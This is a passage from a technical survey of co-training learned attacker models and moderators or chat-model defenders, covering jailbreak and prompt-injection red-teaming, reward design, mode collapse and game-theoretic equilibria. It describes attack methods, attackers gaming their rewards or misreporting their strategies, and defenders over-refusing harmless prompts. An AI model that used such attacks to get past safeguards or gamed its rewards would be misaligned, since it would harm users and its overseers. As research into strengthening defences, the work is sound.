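| Original advertisement, unchanged | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Disguised offer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.63 |

An attacker that has not yet found a good disguise earns about one point under the sum for writing about lamps or copying the seed, but almost nothing under the product. The drawback of the product is that an attacker facing a strong moderator may score near zero on every attempt and have little to learn from.

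Judging whether an attack is still harmful is easier with a chat model than on a platform. If the chat model gives dangerous instructions, the attack worked, whatever the prompt looked like. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025), which attacks models that read images, relies on this. Its generated questions have no labels, so a separate safety model scores the answers, and the attacker's reward is that score multiplied by a score for correct formatting. On the marketplace there is no answer to score, so the judge has to decide from the post alone whether it still offers medicine.

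A threshold can replace the second factor. Zhang and colleagues, whose guardrail writes safety notes for a chat model, also trained an attacker. When they rewarded it only for eliciting unsafe answers, it drifted away from the requests it was supposed to make. They now reward it only if its text is similar enough to the original request, and they check this before querying the target model, which saves computation. Wallace and colleagues also use validity checks in GPT-Red. However, a good code word makes a post less similar to the original, so a strict similarity threshold can rule out the best disguises.

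Markasserithodi and colleagues checked their judge on 100 pairs of prompts and answers. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average score from three human raters. The raters were authors of the paper, and in two of the three pairings they agreed only moderately with each other.

### What a learned attacker adds

Unlike DuoGuard, CHASE compares training on a learned attacker's prompts with training on prompts from an existing attack method. Its attacker starts without any examples of jailbreaks and has to find its own. The team trained one chat model on this attacker's successful prompts and a second, in the same way, on prompts from PAIR, which uses a language model to revise a jailbreak until it works. It then tested both models against five published attack methods, including PAIR. The score combines whether the model answered and how specific and convincing its answer was. Training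 on the learned attacker's prompts lowered the average score by 43.2 percent, from 0.479 to 0.272, while training on PAIR's prompts lowered it by 28.6 percent. The PAIR-trained model did well against PAIR and much worse against methods that work differently.

This is more direct evidence for learned attackers than anything in DuoGuard, but it covers only one chat model, and language models did all the scoring. Some attacks remained strong against the model trained on the learned attacker's prompts. PAIR, which revises its prompt after each refusal, lost only 20 to 28 percent of its score.

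The defending model initially answered nearly every successful attack prompt, so most GRPO groups gave it little to learn from. After GRPO it refused 48 percent of these prompts, up from none. The team then sampled many answers per prompt with high randomness and used the best refusals for supervised training, mixed with harmless requests. Where no sample was a refusal, another model wrote one. A marketplace could use the same method on disguises that fool its moderator every time.

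Bullwinkel and colleagues, who also attack chat models, measured how much training improves the attacker. Before training, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on 23.3 percent of the requests in one benchmark, using a single message for each. After training, with the same instructions, it succeeded on 79.1 percent. Models whose safety training had been removed did badly as attackers. Most succeeded on less than a quarter of requests with one message, so willingness to write harmful text is evidently not enough to get past a defence.

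### Scoring several things at once

Bullwinkel and colleagues give the attacker two rewards, both scored by GPT-4.1. One concerns the target's answer, and the other concerns the attacker's own prompt, which the first reward judges only indirectly. Each takes three marks from 0 to 10. The reward for the answer is

A = a (c + d) / 200,

where a is how well the answer matches the harmful request, c is how harmful it is and d is how detailed. An off-topic answer earns nothing because a is 0. The formula does have a gap, since an answer that is on topic and very detailed but entirely harmless (a = 10, c = 0, d = 10) earns 0.5. The reward for the prompt has the same form, with faithfulness to the request multiplying the sum of coherence and adherence to the assigned strategy. This discourages both drift and gibberish.

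Adding two such rewards before GRPO normalises them can hide one of them. Suppose four attack prompts get the scores below, with the prompt reward weighted half as much as the answer reward.

| Prompt | Answer reward | Prompt reward | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.05 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.95 | +0.45 |
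| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | +1.05 | +1.34 |

If the rewards are added before they are normalised, the better-written prompts have almost the same advantage as the worse ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues use GDPO, which normalises each reward within its group, takes their weighted sum and normalises again over the batch (here, the four prompts). Prompt quality then affects the advantage, but so does noise, because a judge's arbitrary choice between 0.5 and 0.6 gets the same boost as a real difference.

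They measured the effect on the defenders trained alongside these attackers. Attacks from one benchmark succeeded 21.8 percent of the time when training used GDPO and 30.4 percent when it did not. Each figure is an average over three runs, and the runs without GDPO varied so much (a standard deviation of 14.9 points) that the benefit is uncertain.

Some exploits also needed fixed rules. In longer conversations, the attacker often began answering the harmful request itself instead of asking the target, so the prompt reward now drops to zero when the text contains signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists. Defenders get no reward if they answer an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, which can confuse the scorer.

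### Staying close to a reference model

Most of these systems also penalise the attacker for moving away from a reference model. The idea is that the starting model writes plausible text, so an attacker that stays near it will too. Deng and colleagues' theory gives the exact trade-off. The ideal attacker writes a text with a probability proportional to

p_ref(x) × exp(r / β).

The rewards for the lamp and the disguised offer differ by 3.41. With β = 1, the ratio of the lamp's probability to the disguised offer's is about 30 times what it was under the reference model. With β = 5, it is about twice as high. With DuoGuard's β of 0.01, the formula puts practically no limit on the attacker, and the label checks, very low learning rate and single pass through the pairs probably restrain it more.

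The choice of reference also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare the attacker with its frozen starting point. Ilin and colleagues compare it with its version from the previous iteration, so small changes can add up over iterations. Ilin and colleagues also found that algorithms with looser constraints than GRPO, such as PPO, quickly ruined the attacker when its rewards did not vary enough. It began to output repeated code comments and long strings of the word "and".

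A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the text readable, but it does not distinguish a new disguise from a lost meaning, because both depart from what that model would have written. The label therefore still needs a separate check.

### When the attacker repeats itself

An attacker that finds a tactic that works tends to use it for everything. This *mode collapse* happens because GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group. Suppose an attacker uses code words half the time and split offers the other half, and they succeed on 80 and 60 percent of attempts respectively. The average is 70 percent, so code words get a positive advantage and split offers a negative one, even though split offers usually work. Training keeps shifting probability towards code words until the attacker hardly ever splits an offer. The moderator then gets almost no practice against split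 offers, and the attacker rarely returns to them even after the moderator has learned the code words.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained an attacker that came to present almost every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two remedies that act on *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the model's next word is. The first, a bonus for unpredictability at the start of each prompt, produced more varied settings, such as documentaries and training courses. However, the attack success rate fell from 83.9 to 73.4 percent, and a slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. The second, which rebalances the updates to hold entropy steady, had no effect on variety or success. In both cases the attacker still placed requests in an innocent fictional or professional setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that a reward for variety has to be defined in terms of strategies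 rather than words.

The CHASE attacker also converged on fiction and role-play, and the defender refused most harmless prompts of that kind. It refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but it answered only 44.4 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which look harmful but aren't. It answered 96 percent of those about the privacy of public figures and 8 percent of those set in games or stories. Its score on a general test of conversation fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend these refusals as a trade-off for blocking the most common jailbreaks, citing Yi Liu and colleagues, who found in 2023 that 98 percent of jailbreak prompts collected online involved some kind of pretending. But novelists and game players also write prompts that involve pretending, and refusing the harmless ones is over-blocking.

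*DACE* (2026), which also deals with chat models, defines a reward on strategies. The attacker declares the risk type and style of each attack, and it earns extra reward for combinations it has rarely tried. It could therefore cheat by writing the same kind of attack each time and declaring a different one. To check for this, the developers relabelled 4,000 rewrites from three points in training with a separate classifier. They deliberately kept this classifier out of the reward, since an attacker rewarded for satisfying it would have learned its blind spots. The declarations did not match the new labels less over training, as they would have if the attacker had been learning to misreport. The developers attribute the mismatches to attacks that fall between two types. To reduce the incentive to misreport, they also halve the variety reward when an attack fails and keep it small relative to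 the reward for success.

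## Training the attacker and the moderator together

An attacker trained against a fixed moderator gains little by finding a second tactic once it has one that works. If the moderator keeps learning, the first tactic stops earning reward and the attacker has to find another. How well this works depends partly on the training schedule, which sets when each side learns and against which opponents.

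### Five schedules

| Schedule | How it works | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attacker | Only the moderator learns | One model in training | The moderator learns this attacker's habits and then has nothing left to learn |
| Alternating rounds | One side learns while the other stays fixed, then they swap | Two models, trained in turn | Each side overfits to the current version of the other, and the two can go round in circles |
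| Simultaneous updates | Two separate models both learn at every step | Two models in training at once | Neither side has a stable opponent, so training can be erratic |
| One model in both roles | The same weights write attacks and resist them | Little more memory than a single model | The two roles interfere with each other |
| One attacker, many moderators | The attacker meets different moderators in different episodes | Several moderators to run | If the moderators are too alike, one attack beats them all |

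An attacker and a moderator trained together can cycle between the same tactics without making the moderator more robust. Suppose the marketplace's attacker can use code words or split offers, and the moderator catches 90 percent of offers that use the tactic it last practised on and 50 percent of the others. After a round on code words, the attacker switches to split offers and gets half of them through. The moderator then practises on split offers until only 10 percent get through, but its catch rate on code words falls back to 50 percent, so the attacker returns to those. Attack success falls from 50 to 10 percent in every round, which looks like progress, but a seller who picks the tactic the moderator did not just practise on still gets half of their offers through. Training on a mixture of old and new attacks could produce a moderator that catches 80 percent of offers using either tactic,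 which would be much safer.

A team can check whether training is going in circles by saving both models at intervals and testing every saved attacker against every saved moderator. *MAGIC* includes such a test, using 320 harmful requests to a chat model. The attackers grew stronger early on, the defending model adapted quickly, and later attackers succeeded less often. Wallace and colleagues ran a similar test and found that later attackers did better than early ones against nearly every version of the defender. Neither pair of models seems to have gone in circles.

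Alternating rounds of training can be short. Zhang and colleagues used four rounds to train an attacker and a guardrail that writes safety notes for a chat model. The guardrail trained for 250, 250, 100 and 100 steps, and the attacker for 200, 200, 100 and 100. Both improved from round to round when tested against fixed opponents.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, the system of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, a single chat model attacks and defends. An episode runs as follows.

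1. The model receives a harmful or harmless request from WildJailbreak, a public collection, with instructions to rewrite it as an attack.
2. It reasons in private and then outputs the rewritten prompt.
3. The same model, now under the defender's instructions, sees only that prompt. It also reasons in private before it answers.
4. A separate safety classifier labels three things: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

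The defender gains points for a harmless answer, and additional points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. The attacker gets the opposite score on each count, so it can win either by drawing out a harmful answer or by provoking a refusal of a harmless prompt. On the marketplace, the attacker could provoke such a refusal by rewording a member's question about old tablets until it sounded like an offer. A platform could get benign look-alikes this way without collecting them.

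Another term rewards the attacker for keeping the seed's label. The classifier labels the rewritten prompt, not the seed, so if the attacker turns a harmful seed into a lamp advertisement, the prompt counts as harmless and the defender incurs no penalty for answering it. Half of the seeds go to the defender unchanged, so it also trains on plain requests.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues found it critical to normalise advantages separately for each role when training one set of weights on opposite rewards. Suppose the defender wins three games out of four, scoring +1, +1, +1 and −1, while the attacker scores −1, −1, −1 and +1. If the algorithm normalises all eight scores together, the one successful attack has an advantage of +1. If it normalises each role separately, that attack gets +1.73 and the three failed ones get −0.58 each, so the update concentrates on the rare success.

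The attacks did become more varied. For comparison, the team trained an attacker against a fixed chat model, then had GPT-4o sort about 250 late attacks from each run into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed model used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, 86.3 percent of the time, while no tactic exceeded 29.8 percent in the co-trained system. The "effective number" of tactics, which equals the plain count when an attacker uses all of them equally often, was 4.6 with co-training and 1.9 with the fixed model. By the end, the attacker trained against the fixed model also kept its seed's label only about 60 percent of the time. Training against an opponent that also changes thus seems to reduce mode collapse without any explicit reward for variety.

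The gain for the defender is smaller. The table compares co-training to reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts, and both include some ordinary supervised training. Each cell gives attack success rates before training, after training on fixed prompts, and after co-training.

| Chat model | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4 / 56.6 / 48.9% | 39.0 / 21.4 / 22.2% | 27.8 / 15.9 / 16.1% |
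| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2 / 50.5 / 37.2% | 21.7 / 10.4 / 10.6% | 13.1 / 8.4 / 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 / 25.9 / 21.4% | 54.0 / 23.0 / 23.9% | 25.9 / 13.7 / 14.4% |

Co-training clearly outperforms training on fixed prompts on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training seeds, though in plain form. On the other two benchmarks, the two methods perform about the same, except for the largest model on HarmBench. Most of the improvement over the starting models came from reinforcement learning itself.

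The supervised training mixed into co-training accounts for some of this. Without it, co-training cut the 14-billion-parameter model's rate on WildJailbreak to 27.2 percent, but its win rate on a test of ordinary conversation dropped from 36.9 to 21.0 percent. Adding the supervised training fully restored the win rate but reduced robustness by ten points.

Private reasoning mattered mostly for Llama. Without it, the co-trained Llama model answered only 52.8 percent of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, down from 98.4 percent before training. With it, the model answered 85.2 percent, and supervised training raised that to 93.6 percent. For the largest Qwen model, private reasoning made a difference of less than one percentage point.

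With shared weights, the self-play run took about 45 percent longer than training on fixed prompts and needed no extra memory. The typical failure of weight sharing appeared in the same Llama model, where the attacker began refusing to write attacks. Of 4,527 attacks sampled from the later part of training, 25 percent were refusals, compared with about 0.1 percent for the Qwen models. In one run the attacker refused even to reword a question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge. Refusals are harmless text, so they give the defender nothing to practise on, but Llama's defender still improved.

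### Separate models

*MAGIC* uses two models and trains them in alternating rounds. It argues that in a shared model, attack and defence pull the same weights in opposite directions, a *gradient conflict*, so each update partly undoes the other. Separate weights also allow the attacker to be trained differently. An ordinary Llama model refused to rewrite harmful requests, so before reinforcement learning, the developers gave their attacker supervised training on thousands of rewritten prompts in 20 styles, with the reasoning behind each one written by another language model.

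The defender's reward has two parts, one for giving a harmless answer and one for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the negative of that sum, plus a format reward for keeping its reasoning separate from the finished prompt. The defender has no format reward, because requiring it to reason in a set format made it refuse more often. With the requirement, it answered 70.0 percent of the XSTest prompts that look harmful but are harmless, compared with 94.5 percent without it.

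The refusal part of the reward depends on the seed's label, but nothing in the reward checks whether that label still fits the rewritten prompt. If each part is worth one point, the attacker gets −2 when its attack is refused and +2 when it succeeds. It gets 0 when it turns a harmful seed into a harmless request and the defender answers harmlessly. An attacker that keeps losing can therefore improve its score by dropping the harm, and the defender then loses a point for not refusing a harmless request. The attacker's supervised training may have limited this problem, since the finished 7-billion-parameter model refused hardly any more harmless prompts than the original. The 14-billion-parameter model did get worse, with the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered falling from 93.6 to 88.8 percent.

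*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2026) introduces AdvGame, which updates separate attacker and defender chat models at every step. The game is not zero-sum, meaning one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Paulus and colleagues point out that in a zero-sum game the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. This is easy to do and teaches the defender little. In AdvGame, gibberish doesn't meet the attacker's goal, because the attacker tries to make the defender comply when the seed request is harmful and refuse when it is harmless.

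AdvGame also replaces scores with comparisons, partly because language models are better at comparing two answers than at grading one. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender writes two answers to each. The judge picks the better answer in each pair, then compares the two prompts based on the answers they received. A prompt that keeps the seed's meaning always beats one that doesn't. The winners and losers become training data for a version of DPO, the pairwise method that DuoGuard also uses.

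AdvGame's third departure is to generate its training attacks and answers with a running average of each model's recent versions instead of the latest one, so that a single bad update doesn't immediately distort the next batch. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5 7B and several variants.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
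| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| Separate models trained with GRPO on scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame without the running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

PAIR, an attack program that adapts to its target, succeeded 7.2 percent of the time against the final AdvGame model, compared with 37.2 percent against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame had no advantage against GCG, another adaptive attack, which searches for strings that need not be readable. GCG succeeded 25.3 percent of the time against AdvGame and 23.4 percent against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's training keeps the attacker close to natural language, so it doesn't cover attacks like GCG.

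Llama did less well. AdvGame lowered Llama's rate on DAN only from 49.3 to 42.0 percent, while Self-RedTeam lowered it to 32.3. After AdvGame training, Llama answered 69.9 percent of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, down from 98.8 percent and slightly less than Self-RedTeam's version.

### What the attacker's training adds

The last two rows of the table help show where the gain comes from. Leaving the attacker untrained, apart from its output format, roughly doubled attack success on WildJailbreak and barely changed it on HarmBench. Removing the running average did far more damage on all three benchmarks. So training the attacker helps, but in this system a stable source of training text helped more. A team with disappointing co-training results might do better to check the stability of its training text before trying a stronger attacker.

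The equivalent experiment in *MAGIC* came out differently. With the attacker frozen after its supervised stage, 12.7 percent of disguised harmful prompts got through, compared with 19.8 percent for the full system. But the frozen-attacker version answered only 81.2 percent of XSTest's harmless look-alikes, compared with 94.5 percent for the full system, and its conversation score was ten points lower. A third version, trained on plain harmful requests without an attacker, also let 12.7 percent through, but it refused half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. In this experiment, co-training reduced wrong refusals but let somewhat more attacks succeed.

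The two results contradict each other less than they seem to, because a comparison at a single operating point cannot distinguish a better model from a more cautious one. The pattern in *MAGIC* would be the more valuable of the two on a platform, where harmless posts vastly outnumber violations.

### One attacker against many defenders

The largest published co-training effort by far is OpenAI's GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026. They estimate that it used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models. GPT-Red mainly concerns prompt injection. The attacker started from GPT-5.5 and trains against a set of separate defenders in a seven-step loop.

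1. The program picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, with its conversation and files, and picks one defender.
2. It picks a place where the attacker may insert text, usually the result of one tool the defender uses, and sets a goal, such as leaking private data. The attacker also learns what a real outsider might know.
3. The attacker drafts attacks, tries them on the defender, revises them and submits one. The program throws the trial runs away.
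4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Each side receives its reward, the attacker for reaching the goal and the defender for finishing its original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both.

Giving invalid attacks a reward of zero serves the same purpose as requiring label preservation in moderation. An attacker free to edit anything could win by changing parts of the system that no outsider can reach, and the defender would learn nothing useful from losing. The defender also earns nothing if it abandons the task at the first sign of trouble, so it can't use quitting as a shortcut.

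The trial runs give the attacker far more feedback than a marketplace gives its sellers. The attacker sometimes receives everything the defender wrote and did, and it often receives the probability of each word.

Wallace and colleagues tested the schedule itself on a smaller scale, using a smaller GPT-5-series model as the defender and tasks in which a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions. They compared three attackers: a frozen language model that wrote attacks on request, the same kind of model with the ability to test and revise its attacks, and a co-trained attacker. The defender trained against the co-trained attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. The team also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. It beat that defender often but did worse against others, and its attacks were more repetitive, much as Liu, Jiang and colleagues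 found.

Co-training with only one defender did not remove mode collapse, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding many defenders helped, especially when each was robust to something different, because no single attack then worked on all of them and the attacker had to probe the defender it faced. In one experiment, an attacker was trained against nine frozen defenders. Many of the attacks that succeeded against one defender failed when replayed on the other eight, so the attacker had been tailoring them.

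OpenAI then used the attacker, GPT-Red, to generate prompts for training GPT-5.6. For one test, the team ranked GPT-Red's strongest attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It also withheld from training one data set from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, where the model uses tools to work on software. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks on each of these held-out sets, and 89 percent on the set where it did best.

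Holding back the stronger half of the attacks is a demanding test of whether training on easy attacks prepares a model for hard ones, but it doesn't test the model against an unfamiliar attacker, because the same attacker wrote both halves. A new exercise, in which GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model in turn and succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4 percent of the time, has the same limitation. Resistance to attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning rose from 5.2 percent in GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent in GPT-5.6, but the models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI had been adding attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors to its training since GPT-5.2. Once the team had corrected one grading error, GPT-5.6 had also withstood every attack in a public collection that people wrote for a 2025 competition, but those attacks were fixed texts whose writers had no chance to adapt.

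Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on content-policy attacks, the kind closest to moderation, and they give no comparable results for these attacks. They describe two filters for this training. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation, because the user gains nothing new. The other rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible conversations. A marketplace would want a similar check on whether its simulated posts are plausible.

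### Shared weights or separate models?

Paulus and colleagues raise two objections to using one model as both attacker and defender, in addition to the gradient conflict that *MAGIC* describes. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks under the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender, since a user might find those instructions. The shared model may also refuse to write attacks, as Llama did.

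Liu, Jiang and colleagues answer most of these objections. They argue that a second model would double the memory needed or force the team to swap weights in and out, and that a model that attacks itself searches for its own blind spots and does not overfit to a separate attacker's habits. The refusals came from Llama, while the Qwen models trained under the same scheme hardly refused. To address the danger of a defender that knows how to attack, they suggest extra instructions against its attack prompts, a second classifier to monitor the output, and controlled release, which reduce the risk but do not remove it.

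The refusals are also weaker evidence against sharing weights than they seem, because teams that used separate models met the same problem. *MAGIC* needed its supervised stage because an ordinary Llama model would not rewrite harmful requests, and Paulus and colleagues replaced their Llama attacker with a version whose safety training had been removed. Separate weights do let a team choose a compliant attacker without making the defender less safe. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues started their shared model from a version without safety training, refusals to write attacks fell to 7 percent, but the finished defender answered only 80.6 percent of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, compared with 93.6 percent when they started from the ordinary model.

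Both teams' direct comparisons put Self-RedTeam well behind separate models, but the results are hard to interpret. *MAGIC* reports that its training cut attack success on WildGuardTest from 36.5 to 2.3 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, while Self-RedTeam cut it only to 25.5 percent. However, the classifier that scored this test had also supplied the reward in *MAGIC*'s training, and Self-RedTeam had trained with a different one. With GPT-4o as the judge and new attacks generated by PAIR, the success rates were 25.3 percent for *MAGIC* and 31.9 percent for Self-RedTeam.

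The computing budgets differ even more. Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained on four GPUs for two to four hours, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on sixteen GPUs of the same type, or up to 768 GPU-hours. Some of AdvGame's lead may come from more training. The fairest comparison in Paulus and colleagues' table is the row with separate models trained by GRPO on scores, because its method is closest to Self-RedTeam's. It did nearly twice as well as Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak and only a little better on the other two benchmarks, but it still differed in the attacker's reward as well as the weights.

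One experiment suggests the opposite. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single chat model in both roles, and adds a memory of past failures. Removing the shared model from this system raised attack success for all six kinds of attack on all four chat models tested. For Qwen2.5 7B, average attack success rose from about 2 to about 6 percent, compared with about 5 percent when the memory was removed instead.

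The memory is useful whatever one thinks of sharing, because it guards against going round in circles. It stores prompts that the defender failed on and requests that the attacker could not turn into a successful attack. It replays them in order of

(1 − r) + c √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where r is the latest reward on that item, n the number of times it has come up again, N the size of the pool and c a constant. Take a pool of 100 with c = 0.5. A disguise that the moderator still handles badly (r = 0.1) after nine replays scores 1.24. A milder failure (r = 0.4) that has never come up again scores 1.67 and goes first. Items leave the pool once the model handles them well.

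The memory cannot fix the system's tendency to refuse safe prompts. Wang and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests and no harmless ones, with a reward that gives full marks for any safe refusal. Their trained models refused 24 to 25 percent of the safe prompts in an over-refusal test. This was the lowest rate among the defences they compared, but they give no figure for the models without a defence.

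On this evidence, a shared model is a reasonable choice for a team with little hardware and a starting model that does not refuse to play the attacker. Separate models have produced better results, but no study has yet compared the two approaches using the same judge, reward, computing budget and starting weights.

### What carries over to a small classifier

The attacker and the moderator can share a model only if the moderator is a language model that can write posts as well as judge them. Many platforms use a classifier that outputs only a label, such as DuoGuard's. It cannot write an attack, so the attacker has to be a separate model.

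The gibberish problem raised in AdvGame also mostly disappears, because with only two labels, an attacker that seeks the wrong label is also seeking the moderator's loss. The remaining danger is that a rewrite loses the original post's meaning. The attacker should earn nothing for such a rewrite, and the moderator should not be penalized for approving it. GPT-Red's rule for invalid attacks meets the first requirement, and the second is met if the judge labels the post after rewriting, as in Self-RedTeam. Harmless seeds carry over directly to moderation, and they matter more for a platform than for a chat model.

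A population of opponents takes little memory when the opponents are small. At two bytes per parameter, a classifier with half a billion parameters takes up 1 gigabyte, and a 7-billion-parameter attacker takes up 14. The marketplace could keep nine old moderators in less memory than the attacker uses, and add its existing keyword filter as a tenth opponent. The attacker would then have to identify which one it faced. Training against a population of opponents prevented mode collapse for OpenAI's language models, but this is untested for classifiers, and nine successive versions of one classifier may share too many weaknesses to help.

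Training the attacker and the moderator in alternating rounds suits a small moderator, because a small classifier trains quickly. DuoGuard retrains its classifier on all the data collected so far, which also keeps old attacks in the training set. However, a classifier that generates no text cannot use private reasoning.

The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested a guardrail with 3 billion parameters as an input filter. The test prompts had already fooled a chat model and came from an attack method not used in the guardrail's training. The guardrail caught 98.8 percent of them on average, while Qwen3Guard, which has 8 billion parameters, caught 77.2 percent. Zhang's guardrail looks up two similar attacks in a store of past ones before it decides, and adding the new attacks to the store raised its figure to nearly 100 percent without retraining. A marketplace could easily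 do the same, because its reviewers confirm violations every day. However, the harmless prompts in the test were again only mathematics and exam questions, which don't resemble violations.

None of these tests could measure over-blocking as finely as a platform needs. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a model that answered all of them could still refuse about 1 percent of such prompts in general. That would be far too many on a platform where violations are rare.

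## What an equilibrium between attacker and moderator guarantees

Tests can cover only some of the attacks a moderator will face, so some teams that train attacker and moderator together have tried to prove what that training leads to. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that once their system reaches an equilibrium, its chat model answers every possible prompt safely. Deng and colleagues prove that DuoGuard's training converges to an equilibrium. Both proofs apply to simplified versions of the training that leave out much of what makes moderation hard.

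### The min-max formula

The mathematics comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ is the set of the classifier's adjustable numbers. The loss L is high when the classifier is wrong. S is the set of changes δ that the attacker may make, such as shifting every pixel by at most a small amount. For each image, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts θ to lower the average loss on those worst cases.

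If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no change in S can fool the classifier. But the search for the worst change might miss it. Mądry and colleagues ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and it always ended at similar losses. They took this as evidence that the search is reliable, though it doesn't rule out a rare, much worse change.

A trained attacker replaces the search. If φ stands for the attacker's adjustable numbers and x̃ for the text it writes from a seed x, the formula becomes

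min over θ of max over φ of E[ L(θ, x̃, y) ]

The set S no longer appears. It limited the attacker and also preserved the label, because a tiny change to every pixel does not turn a cat into a dog. No simple limit on the number of changes preserves the label for text. Replacing one word can turn an offer of tablets into an offer of a lamp, while rewriting every word can leave the offer intact. A judge therefore has to decide which rewrites to allow.

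The search also started afresh on every image, whereas a trained attacker tends to repeat the kinds of attack it has learned. A moderator that stops everything the attacker now writes may still miss attacks the attacker could learn to write. Because both sides keep learning, the result also depends on which side was trained last.

### A game with two disguises

Suppose the marketplace's sellers can use disguise A or disguise B, and the marketplace can tune its moderator for either one. The table gives the share of offers that the moderator catches.

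| | Sellers use A | Sellers use B |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator tuned for A | 90% | 30% |
| Moderator tuned for B | 40% | 80% |

A team that trains only against A will report a catch rate of 90 percent, but the rate falls to 30 percent once sellers switch to B. The team retunes for B and catches 80 percent, until the sellers return to A and the rate drops to 40 percent. Retuning for A brings it back to 90 percent. If each side always makes its best reply to the other's last move, the cycle never ends.

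The game does have an equilibrium if both sides mix their options. Let q be the share of offers that use A. A moderator tuned for A catches 90q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 60q percent, and one tuned for B catches 40q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 40q percent. At q = 1/2, both catch 60 percent, so the marketplace gains nothing by preferring either tuning.

Let p be the share of posts that the marketplace checks with the moderator tuned for A. The marketplace then catches 90p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 50p percent of offers that use A and 30p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 50p percent of offers that use B. At p = 0.4 both rates are again 60 percent, so sellers gain nothing by preferring either disguise.

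This pair of mixtures is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The game is *zero-sum*, since every offer the marketplace catches is one the sellers lose. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) give John von Neumann's classical result for such games, which is that when both sides can mix, the outcome under best play is the same whichever side has to commit first. Without mixing, the order matters. A marketplace that commits to one tuning can guarantee only 40 percent, by tuning for B.

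The 60 percent guarantee holds for any mixture of disguises A and B, but it doesn't cover a new disguise C. It also applies only to each post separately. If the marketplace picks a tuning at random for every post, a seller who tries four times gets at least one offer through with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. Even at equilibrium, 40 percent of offers still reach buyers. A moderator that caught 75 percent of both disguises would raise the guarantee to 75 percent, which no mixture of the two existing tunings can do.

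### Why gradual learning also circles

Neural networks learn by *gradient steps*, small changes to their internal numbers in the direction that most improves their score, rather than by jumping straight to a best reply. In this game, even gradual learning does not settle at the equilibrium.

The share of offers caught is 0.6 + (p − 0.4)(q − 0.5), so the marketplace raises p whenever q is above 0.5, and the sellers lower q whenever p is above 0.4. With infinitely small steps, the pair (p, q) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, but with steps of ordinary size it spirals outwards. Starting from p = 0.5 and q = 0.5 with a step size of 0.1, one lap takes about 63 steps. After about 280 steps, the distance from the equilibrium has grown from 0.1 to 0.4, and the marketplace almost stops using one of its tunings for part of each lap.

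Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that the circling occurs across a family of learning algorithms. These algorithms favour the options that have scored best so far, with a penalty that keeps them from committing fully to one option. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium mixes all the options, almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point again and again, whichever penalty each side uses.

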